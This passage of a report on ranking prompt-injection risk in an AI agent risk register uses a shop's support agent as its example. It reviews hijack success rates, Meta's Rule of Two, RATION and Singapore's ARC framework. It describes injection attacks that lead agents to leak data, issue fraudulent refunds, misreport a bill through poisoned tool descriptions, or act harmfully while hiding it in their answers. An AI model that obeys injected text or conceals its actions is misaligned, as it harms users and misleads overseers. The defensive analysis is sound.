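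Cline's release channels can be roughly compared because the agent and its shell were the same for all of them. The agent could reach only credentials in a workflow that shared its cache. The production release workflow did not load that cache, so altered components could not reach it, although the nightly token could be used in place of the production token. The plugin for JetBrains editors was in a separate repository with its own credentials, and Rizwan reports that the flaw never exposed them.

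This supports the view that the access existed but had not been recorded. Without the shared cache, a hijacked agent could still have leaked the Anthropic key, posted nonsense in the issues and misused a temporary machine. Cline would have wanted to prevent these harms, but they would not have put an unauthorised program on its users' computers.

Rizwan's rule is still a sensible default for an agent whose surroundings nobody has tested. Execute permission lets an attacker explore those surroundings and find connections that are missing from the inventory. The register should record "no sensitive access" only after a test has confirmed it. Until then, it should list everything that shares a command-running agent's infrastructure as reachable.

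A small experiment by Goel suggests that cutting off that access works better than trying to detect the injection. Filtering the text read by an agent running on GPT-5.1 reduced unsafe runs from nine in ten to five. In a separate scenario, removing secrets from the agent's environment reduced them from ten in ten to none. The tasks were synthetic and he ran each only ten times per condition, so the exact rates mean little.

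The shop's support agent has no execute permission, so it would pass a rule against combining untrusted input with a shell. The question about shared infrastructure still applies. When the agent calls issue_refund, it changes payment records, and a nightly bookkeeping program with access to the shop's bank account may read those records. The inventory should list that program beside issue_refund. If the shop later lets the agent run scripts on the same server as that program, the register should treat the bank account as within the agent's reach until someone shows that it isn't.

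## Measured hijack rates and the likelihood column

The likelihood column is still blank for the support agent's two register entries, leaked customer data and fraudulent refunds. The shop has no history of hijacks to count, and published success rates for hijacking attacks range from 0% to 94%. Those rates also don't show how many attacks the shop should expect.

### The 2025 experiments

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, showed how much a hijack rate depends on the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo simulator. In each scenario, an agent with a legitimate task came across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

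CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments, which they weren't designed for.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, and it rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Rates varied widely by task. Agents often ran a malicious script but seldom completed a long sequence that involved stealing the user's largest files. The shop's two entries may differ in the same way, because a fraudulent refund takes one tool call and a data leak takes two.

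Later that year, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) described a public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, which paid participants to make agents misbehave. In the paper's example, a user persuades an assistant over several messages to disclose another patient's medical records. This resembles the support agent's situation, where the person making the request may also be the attacker. According to the report on a 2026 successor, the competition showed that a model's family and training mattered more to its resistance than its general capability.

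*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested published defences against adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. The 2026 report cites it as evidence that such attacks easily bypass defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. If a supplier quotes 0%, the shop should ask whether the attackers in the supplier's tests knew about the defence and could adjust to it.

### The 2026 competition

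The successor, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed public figures. It reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen, and in each the attacker controlled a single piece of text. One scenario used a marketing email that told an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

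In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants succeeded against every model at least once. Tool-calling agents, the type closest to the support agent, were the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 4.8% across all models.

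Attacks also transferred between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An organisation with several agents shouldn't treat their hijack likelihoods as independent, because one email template might hijack them all.

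Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, and say the rates don't measure how often real attacks happen. Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger writing to the shop would have to guess both. But the rates are averages that include beginners' failures, so a skilled attacker could do better. An attacker could also keep writing to the support agent, which the competition's rules didn't allow.

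### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan has turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, and developers now report their results on it in system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models). According to the Claude Opus 5 card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections.

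The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan writes and runs itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results from 1 December 2026. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

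The choice of model can therefore change the rate about forty-fold. The shop should record in its inventory which model and version the support agent runs on, and reopen the register entry when the model changes. Google's results show how quickly an entry can go out of date, since its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the earlier competition.

The low figures don't show how much higher the rates would be against a determined attacker with new ideas. Benchmarks of this kind replay attacks that people have already found, and developers train against similar ones. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, and OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, which helps, but a rate of 2% against collected attacks is still more comparable to CAISI's 11% than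 to its 81%.

New attacks keep appearing, too. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for people who find them, up from $40,000 in the earlier competition. The security vendor PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built on long office tasks, has the highest success rates on every provider's leading models. It also claims that no other known benchmark has had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, but the tracker's 2.5% contradicts this.

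### Eight rates for one model

Even for the same model, reported hijack rates can differ widely. The table lists rates for Claude Opus 4.5 from Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks.

| Rate | Test | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
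| 0.5% | 2026 competition | Successes as a share of all attempts |
| 1.4% | Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | Successes as a share of an automated attacker's attacks |
| 2.5% | Rerun of the competition's successful attacks | Successes as a share of 2,679 attacks that had beaten some model |
| 4.7% | Gray Swan's strong attacks | Success on one attempt |
| 8.0% | Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Successes as a share of an automated attacker's attacks |
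| 33.6% | Gray Swan's strong attacks | At least one success in 10 attempts |
| 35.1% | 2026 competition | Scenarios that anyone broke at least once |
| 63% | Gray Swan's strong attacks | At least one success in 100 attempts |

The first and seventh rows come from the same contest. Most attempts failed, but the successes were spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A supplier could truthfully quote the figure from either row. The shop needs the per-attempt rate if it plans to multiply by the number of hostile emails it receives. Multiplying a rate that already covers 15 or 100 attempts would count the repetition twice.

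Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that screen what it reads, can matter more than the choice between two good models. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. If the shop builds its agent directly on the model, it may not get the same safeguards, so it should find out which rate applies.

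Hijack rates also depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Neither setting is much like a support mailbox. Published rates for the same model can also differ on what looks like the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, probably because the selection of attacks differed.

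### One hundred hostile emails

Suppose each hostile email to the support agent succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n emails fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 1,000 emails |
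|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 competition) | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.2% (Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark) | 2% | 18% | 86% |

A better model gives less protection than the percentages suggest. At a 1% hijack rate, an attacker needs to send 69 emails for an even chance of success. At 0.2%, the attacker needs 347, which takes little more effort with a script.

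The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. One reason is that repeated attempts succeeded less often than it implies. If attempts on Opus 4.5 had been independent at 4.7% each, at least one of ten would have succeeded 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3.0% within 15 attempts, and the measured figure is 2.0%.

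The formula's result is too high because an average rate combines easy targets with hard ones. If half of all support agents are hijacked by 2% of hostile emails and the other half by none, the average rate is 1%. But sending each agent a hundred hostile emails would hijack only 43% of them, because repeated attempts don't work on the resistant half. The shop doesn't know which half its own agent is in.

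Other effects push the true figure up. The support agent answers its mail, so an attacker can see how it reacted and adjust the next message. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the agent, as Khan did with Cline's triage agent, and send the shop only the email that worked. An attack that works once is also likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half succeeded a second time. So after one fraudulent refund, the chance that an identical email succeeds might be nearer 50% than 1%.

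Successes in the competition grew roughly in line with attempts, which is some evidence that participants as a group didn't learn rapidly. The count for a few models did jump when someone found a template that worked widely. The formula gives the shop a reasonable first estimate, but it could be off by more than a factor of two.

### Whether impact should decide the rank

These calculations suggest a shortcut for the register. Anyone can email the support agent as often as they like, and each email costs almost nothing. If an attacker keeps sending them, any success rate above zero makes a hijack likely. If the same is true of every agent that strangers can write to, all of those agents would get the same high likelihood rating, and the register should rank them by impact alone.

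The number of hostile emails is the weakest part of the estimate. If each has a 0.2% chance of hijacking the agent, five a year give a 1% likelihood of at least one hijack, and 500 give 63%. If the shop scores the impact of a data leak at 0.75, its exposure would be 0.75% in the first case and 47% in the second, which are Low and Moderate by the labels in NIST's sample register. On a five-point likelihood scale, the two estimates would probably fall at or near opposite ends. Experiments on hijack rates can't settle which estimate is right, because they all start with an attack and so don't measure how often attacks occur.

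A risk manager can make a case for a lower likelihood score. Hijack rates are falling on tests that compare a model with its predecessor, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The two incidents also caused little known harm, since nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak and the injection at Cline is likely but unconfirmed. Registers usually score what is likely to happen, and most organisations that run agents that act on external data may never face a capable attacker.

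The measured rates did fall, but they justify a smaller reduction in the likelihood rating than they seem to. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios fairly represent what attackers will try. The scenarios were also all browser tests run in Anthropic's own software.

The shortage of known victims is even weaker evidence. A hijacked support agent leaves a log of permitted calls, and most of the successful attacks in the competition left no sign in the agent's answer, so a count of reported victims would miss many hijackings. A count of injection attempts in a known volume of real mail over a known period would be better evidence. The shop could start one by searching a sample of its incoming messages for hidden text and for instructions addressed to the agent.

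The shop can also limit the number of attempts, which the shortcut treats as unlimited. If software outside the model passes every message after a sender's third in a day to a person, an attacker needs many addresses to get 347 emails to the model, and the pattern becomes easier to spot. The limit wouldn't stop an attacker who had practised on a copy.

Impact should decide the rank at first, but only because the likelihood is so uncertain. The likelihood column should stay. An accurate entry would read "1% to 63% a year", followed by the assumptions behind it: 5 to 500 hostile emails, a success rate of 0.2% each, the model and version, and the date and type of the test. The shop could lower the upper figure after counting hostile mail, limiting repeated messages, or paying someone to attack its agent with new methods.

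If the shop caps daily refunds, the exact likelihood of fraud matters little because the losses are limited. The harm from a data leak has no such limit, so the shop should score the leak's likelihood at the upper figure until it has evidence for a lower one.

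## Meta's Rule of Two: classifying agents by their combination of powers

An organisation can also classify an agent without estimating how often anyone will attack it, by looking only at what the agent could do if someone hijacked it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, does this with three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
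- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these powers within a session, the period in which it works from one continuous context. If a task needs all three and can't be split across sessions, the agent should not run autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or some other reliable check must validate them. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and claims only that following it avoids the most serious consequences of an attack.

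The post's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, which leaves [BC]. They could run it in a test environment with no private mail, which leaves [AC]. Or they could let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which leaves [AB].

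The shop has fewer choices, because its support address is meant to receive messages from strangers, and without order records the agent could answer only general questions. The shop would therefore have to restrict what the agent can send and pay.

### The lethal trifecta and Chromium's rule

Meta took the name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium added its rule to *Chromium Docs* in 2019, according to Willison (2025). *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake in handling input can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that has all three, though a lot of existing code still breaks the rule, according to the document.

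The other source is the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison, who blamed this combination for EchoLeak, described it in June 2025 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, under his online name, simonw (2025). GitHub's MCP server, for instance, had all three, because it could read public issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data. Suppliers fixed most such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out, but no supplier can do that for a user who combines tools from different sources.

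The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses a hijacked agent that pays a fraudulent refund without leaking any data. Meta's third property includes changing state, which covers the refund. Willison (2025) welcomed this addition in *New prompt injection papers*.

Meta's rule matches Chromium's less closely than the shared name suggests. One of Chromium's three properties is the use of an unsafe language, a flaw programmers can remove by rewriting the code in a safe one. Developers can't remove the corresponding flaw in agents, since any current model may follow injected text. An agent that reads strangers' mail therefore starts with the equivalent of two of Chromium's properties, and under a strict analogy it could not have high privilege at all. Meta splits privilege into [B] and [C] and lets the agent keep one of them.

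### The eight combinations

The classes below are one way to adapt Meta's rule for a risk register. Meta doesn't assign risk levels itself, and the classes cover only prompt injection.

| Combination | Example | Register class | What to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drafts slogans from the shop's own catalogue | Low | Outsiders can't edit the catalogue |
| [A] | Sorts public product reviews by topic | Low | Its output appears as plain text |
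| [B] | Answers the finance team's questions about internal accounts | Low | The accounts hold no text from outsiders |
| [C] | Writes and runs practice programs in an isolated environment | Low | The environment is isolated |
| [AB] | Meta's travel assistant | Medium | Data can't leave by an unlisted route |
| [AC] | Meta's research browser | Medium | It can't reach any system that matters |
| [BC] | Meta's internal coder | Medium | Outsiders can't write to anything it reads |
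| [ABC] | The support agent | High | A person or fixed rule checks its actions |

The support agent gets [A] from read_inbox, [B] from read_orders, and [C] from send_reply and issue_refund. It currently breaks the rule because it has all three properties and can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval.

Meta's travel assistant searches the web and holds a user's private information. A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it made up. The research browser can send requests to any address, so it runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without the user's logged-in accounts. The internal coder changes live company systems with little human involvement, so its developers filter what it reads by author, and a person reviews anything the filter may have blocked by mistake.

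The travel assistant is [AB] even though it can make bookings. *Agents Rule of Two*, a security practitioner's notes on Meta's post of the same name, points out that Meta limits the values a tool will accept instead of taking the tool away. This makes the rule more practical, but reviewers must then judge whether a limit is tight enough to remove a property, and two reviewers could classify the same agent differently. The practitioner doubts some of Meta's limits because filtering code by author is hard when most changes carry no signature, and because Email-Bot's spam arrives in the same inbox as its user's private mail.

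The two incidents show how that judgement can go wrong. A reviewer working from a list of tools would probably have put Copilot in [AB] and Cline's triage agent in [AC]. But Copilot could also send data out through image addresses, and Cline's agent could also reach release credentials through a shared cache, so both had all three properties. An agent with two properties belongs in the top class until someone has tested whether it has the third.

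### Untrusted input with write access

Willison liked the rule but soon objected to its diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. He also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not just private ones. An agent without [B] may write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk", as Willison confirms in an update to his post.

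Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but it leaves very little in [AC]. If the shop removed read_orders, the support agent would lose access to customers' personal data, but it would keep all three properties because it could still change payment records, which are certainly a sensitive system. By this definition, nearly every write permission worth granting also gives the agent [B], and [AC] applies only to agents in some kind of sandbox. A reviewer who took [B] to mean only "private data" would classify a refund agent as [AC] and overlook the risk that money could be stolen.

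Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed a stricter principle in a 2025 paper on design patterns, which simonw quotes. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Ayzenberg interprets an [AC] agent as one whose actions have no serious consequences for its user, so the two positions are close in practice.

A hijacked research browser with no private data could still submit abusive forms or send spam to strangers. Meta lists spam among the threats that its Rule of Two doesn't address. A company would still be responsible for spam its agent sent, so its risk register needs a separate entry for harm to outsiders.

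### Ranking agents within the top class

Useful agents tend to need all three properties. An email assistant has to read messages from outsiders, which arrive in the same mailbox as private ones, and it saves little time if it can't reply. If most of an organisation's agents are in the top class, the classification won't help decide which to fix first. If the shop added an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices of up to $50,000 each, it would be in the same class as the support agent, although one fraudulent payment could cost 250 times as much.

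This is a good reason not to use the rule to rank agents. Meta presents it as a supplement to older security principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, and says that satisfying it is not a "finish line". A reviewer can use it to quickly separate agents that may run unsupervised from those that may not. To rank the second group, the shop still needs the impact column in its register, which would put the invoice agent first.

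The classification is also useful because engineers can change how an agent is classified. The shop has little control over how often a supplier's model follows an injected instruction, but it can remove one of the agent's properties and test that the removal worked.

### Approval by people

An [ABC] agent needs supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that approval works poorly for agents that run in the background.

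Willison raised a related concern in October 2025 about Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. When the agent works in a user's logged-in accounts, the user has to judge which tasks and sites are safe, which he thinks is an unfair burden on almost anyone. Atlas also had a "watch mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept working after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick trial of a new product, but a shop that relied on such a feature without testing it would be recording a control that might not work.

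Suppose an employee at the shop approves 300 drafts a day and one in every 1,000 is hostile. The employee would see a hostile draft about every three days, and it might not look unusual. A reply that contains someone else's order history reads like any other reply unless the screen also shows who sent the email and whose order it is.

Software can make that comparison more reliably than a tired employee, and Meta accepts automatic checks as supervision if they are reliable. Employees could then focus on the refunds that the software can't decide.

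Meta also plans research into using "oversight agents" to approve actions. An oversight agent would be another model, so an attacker could try prompt injection on it too. The tests of adaptive attacks that Willison summarises offer indirect evidence that such an attack might work. In those tests, automated attacks beat PromptGuard, a classifier that Meta offers as a complement to its rule, 94% of the time. A classifier is simpler than an oversight agent, so this figure doesn't directly apply to oversight agents.

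### The session as the unit of classification

An agent can change class while it works. Meta's example is an agent that starts in [AC], with internet access, and then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with its communication turned off. Listing this agent as [AC] in the register would be wrong after the switch, and listing it as [ABC] would be misleading because it never has all three properties at once.

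The switch has to be one-way because the context keeps what the agent has read. An instruction from a web page stays there after the agent leaves the page, and so does any private data the agent reads later. The software around the model can't undo the model's exposure to either during the session, but it can turn off the outbound channel. If the channel came back on, the agent could follow the web page's instruction and send the private data out. The inventory should therefore record the order of the steps and what enforces the switch.

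A new session clears the context, but text stored elsewhere can survive. Díaz, Kern and Olive of Google, quoted by simonw, warn that an agent may save an injected instruction in its memory as a "fact" and act on it in a later, unrelated task. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* doesn't specify whether changing state includes changing the agent's own memory, a question the practitioner raises in notes on the paper. A register should count memory changes as state changes, because memory can carry an attack between sessions, as the cache did between Cline's workflows.

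The shop could take the support agent out of the top class by splitting its work into two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The second would receive only the form, look up the order and prepare the refund. The first session has [A] and the second has [BC], so the stranger's text never reaches the session that can pay. Chromium recommends a similar design to browser developers, in which a low-privilege process converts a complicated file into a simple format before a high-privilege process handles it.

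The design works only if the form cannot carry instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing technical information between models in a strict format, with names of at most 30 characters, but simonw suspects that a creative attacker could fit a harmful command into a name that short. The order records would also have to exclude text that customers type, such as delivery notes. An attacker could still lie about a broken lamp, but that is ordinary refund fraud. The agent could handle only the requests that the form's designers had anticipated.

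### RATION: limits for agents that need all three

If an agent can't be divided in this way, an organisation might control its actions one by one. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from the AI company Perplexity with Purdue and Rutgers universities, describes a system that does this and also tracks how much an agent has done during a task.

Before each task, a language model assigns the user's request to a category, such as cancellations and refunds, and extracts any limits the user stated. These may be a permitted value (the report can go only to a named address), a limit on each action (at most $200 per transfer) or a limit on the total (at most three emails). The category also determines which tools are permitted, based on what agents used in similar past tasks. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that break these rules.

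The category also sets thresholds for the total number of calls, the number of write and execute calls, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is normally the level that 95% of similar past tasks stayed within. When a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated attacks. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the agent alone, followed by the figure for the agent with RATION.

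| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7%, 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% | 80.7%, 80.4% |
| DTap, customer service only | 40.6%, 4.0% | 100%, 100% | 94.4%, 92.5% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7%, 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% | 68.3%, 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5%, 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% | 86.0%, 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8%, 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% | 77.8%, 80.0% |

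Other defences often stopped attacks by preventing the agent from doing its work. One that limited the agent to tools chosen in advance cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. CaMeL, which runs a user's command as restricted code, let 0.2% of the attacks on AgentDyn succeed but completed only 1.1% of the tasks.

The near-zero rates are less impressive than they look because Du and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older model, for every benchmark except DTap. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack on AgentDyn and AgentDojo without a defence, so there would have been little improvement to measure. The DTap test is more useful because it used GPT-5.4 and newer attacks, and about one attack in six still succeeded.

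Most of the protection came from the limits the user stated. On AgentDyn, these alone reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. The list of permitted tools brought the rate down to 5.9%, and the activity thresholds brought it down to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds didn't reduce the rate.

RATION treats the user's request as trusted, but the support agent's requests come from strangers. The 4.0% rate for customer service comes from tests in which an honest user gave the instructions, so the shop can't assume that RATION would work as well for its agent. The shop would have to write the limits itself.

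A call limit also can't stop a single harmful call. The hijack described at the start took four calls, two of them writes. A legitimate refund takes the same four, so a limit that allows the refund also allows the hijack. RATION counts calls within one task, so if the shop treats each email as a task, the count restarts with every hijacked email. The shop therefore still needs a daily total for refunds.

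The activity thresholds are also soft, because the code raises the threshold by half each time it holds a call. A limit of four calls becomes six and then nine. The code consults only the agent, which may have been hijacked. Du and colleagues designed this for tests with nobody present, and expect a system in everyday use to ask its user instead.

RATION doesn't check whether the agent's answers are true. In one test, an attacker added a false rounding rule to the description of a billing tool. The agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could refine their text over as many as 200 runs succeeded in up to 15.7% of the telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% for attacks prepared without that knowledge. Every success from this refinement relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as genuine. When the researchers restored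 the original descriptions before each task, the rate fell to 1.2%, even after the attackers adjusted to the change.

The shop could enforce permitted values and totals in its own code without installing the whole system, for instance by allowing only one refund per order. An activity threshold would help against a different attack, in which a hijacked agent works through hundreds of customers' records. With an initial limit of four calls, the agent would have to get past eleven holds to make 300 calls. If each hold alerted an employee, someone would probably notice before the agent finished.

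## Singapore's ARC framework: a working risk register for agents

With Meta's rule, the shop can decide that its support agent needs supervision, but it still has to write the register entries itself. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) publishes a register with entries already written, as part of the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the framework, which is designed for organisations that review many agents. Developers declare what an agent can do. A central team then looks up the risks that follow, scores them, and requires controls for the serious ones.

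### How a line is built

Each entry in the register combines an element of the agent, a failure mode and a hazard. The element can be a component (the model, its tools, instructions or memory), part of the design (how agents connect, what each may access, how people monitor them) or a capability, meaning something the agent can do on its own. There are three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The nine hazard categories include data breaches, unauthorised control, crime such as fraud, and misinformation.

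One of the paper's examples is prompt injection from malicious websites. The element is the capability to search the internet, the failure mode is external manipulation, and the hazard covers all nine categories. Many other combinations of element, failure mode and hazard make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support.

The ARC framework focuses on capabilities rather than tools because several tools often do the same job, while a single tool, such as GitHub's MCP server, can do many different jobs. A list of controls for each tool would also go out of date quickly.

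| Group | Capability | What the agent can do | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad request into steps | 2 |
| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Give tasks to other agents | 2 |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Choose which tool to call | 1 |
| Interaction | Natural language communication | Converse and write | 6, shared with the next row |
| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Handle images, audio and video | 6, shared with the row above |
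| Interaction | Official communication | Write to outsiders for the organisation, unreviewed | 2 |
| Interaction | Business transactions | Pay, book or make commitments | 2 |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Search the web | 2 |
| Interaction | Computer use | Control a screen, mouse and keyboard | 2 |
| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Call outside software directly | 1 |
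| Operational | Code execution | Write and run code | 2 |
| Operational | File and data management | Read, change and delete files and records | 4 |
| Operational | System management | Change settings and computing resources | 2 |

These 28 capability risks apply only to agents with the matching capability. Another 18 risks come from an agent's components and design and apply to every agent, for a total of 46. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* also lists 46 risks, with 88 controls. A vendor's copy, LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, lists 46 risks and 108 controls because it counts some controls under more than one risk.

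### Scores, thresholds and controls

The team scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. Impact runs from minimal to catastrophic and depends on the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. Likelihood runs from very rare to very likely and depends partly on how easily someone could repeat an attack and how much access they would need.

The organisation then sets a relevance threshold, which is a minimum for each score. Only risks that reach both minimums require controls. NIST instead multiplies likelihood by impact. If the minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ARC excludes a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. It keeps a risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, although the product is lower (12 rather than 15). An organisation that adopts ARC should probably keep every risk with an impact of 5, whatever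 its likelihood.

Controls have three levels. Organisations must adopt Level 0 (cardinal) controls without adaptation. They should adopt Level 1 (standard) controls or adapt them meaningfully. Level 2 (best practice) controls are for high-risk systems.

ARC's levels for prompt injection controls are in an odd order. One Level 0 control puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. David C objected that a model can ignore such markers, and the guidance that LatticeFlow AI reproduces also calls them "not a complete defence". A stronger control, which ARC puts at Level 2, uses a separate model to extract only the fields the agent needs, much like the form in the two-session version of the support agent. Markers are very easy to add, which may explain the order.

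### Two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two invented agents. The first, a web researcher, takes a question, plans the research, searches the web and writes a report. They give injection from websites an impact of 4, because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. They rate the likelihood of injection as 5, because several real cases have demonstrated the attack and the attacker needs no access to the system.

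The second agent builds simple web apps from a user's description and puts them in a staging environment for testing. Khoo and colleagues give the risk of it deleting database tables or files an impact score of 3, because the app never reaches production, and a likelihood score of 4, because a Replit coding agent had already done this. This agent's company is more cautious, so it sets a lower threshold.

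| | Web researcher | App-building coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Applicable risks stated in the text | 38 | 48 |
| Applicable risks counted from the current register | 28 | 37 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Relevant risks stated in the text | 10 | 25 |
| Relevant risks in the paper's full score sheet | 9 | No sheet |

The ten risks relevant to the researcher lead to 17 controls. But the totals in the text can't come from the current register, because one of them, 48, is more than the whole register contains. The text also cites risk numbers as high as 054, while the register stops at 046.

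The totals of 38 and 48 probably come from an earlier version. GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks*, an older and longer list, gives 10 risks for the researcher's capabilities and 20 for the coder's. Adding 28 risks common to every agent would give exactly 38 and 48. Only three of the ten risk numbers that the text cites for the researcher are among the nine that its score sheet marks as relevant. An organisation that copied the ten numbers would therefore require controls for seven risks that the sheet does not mark as relevant.

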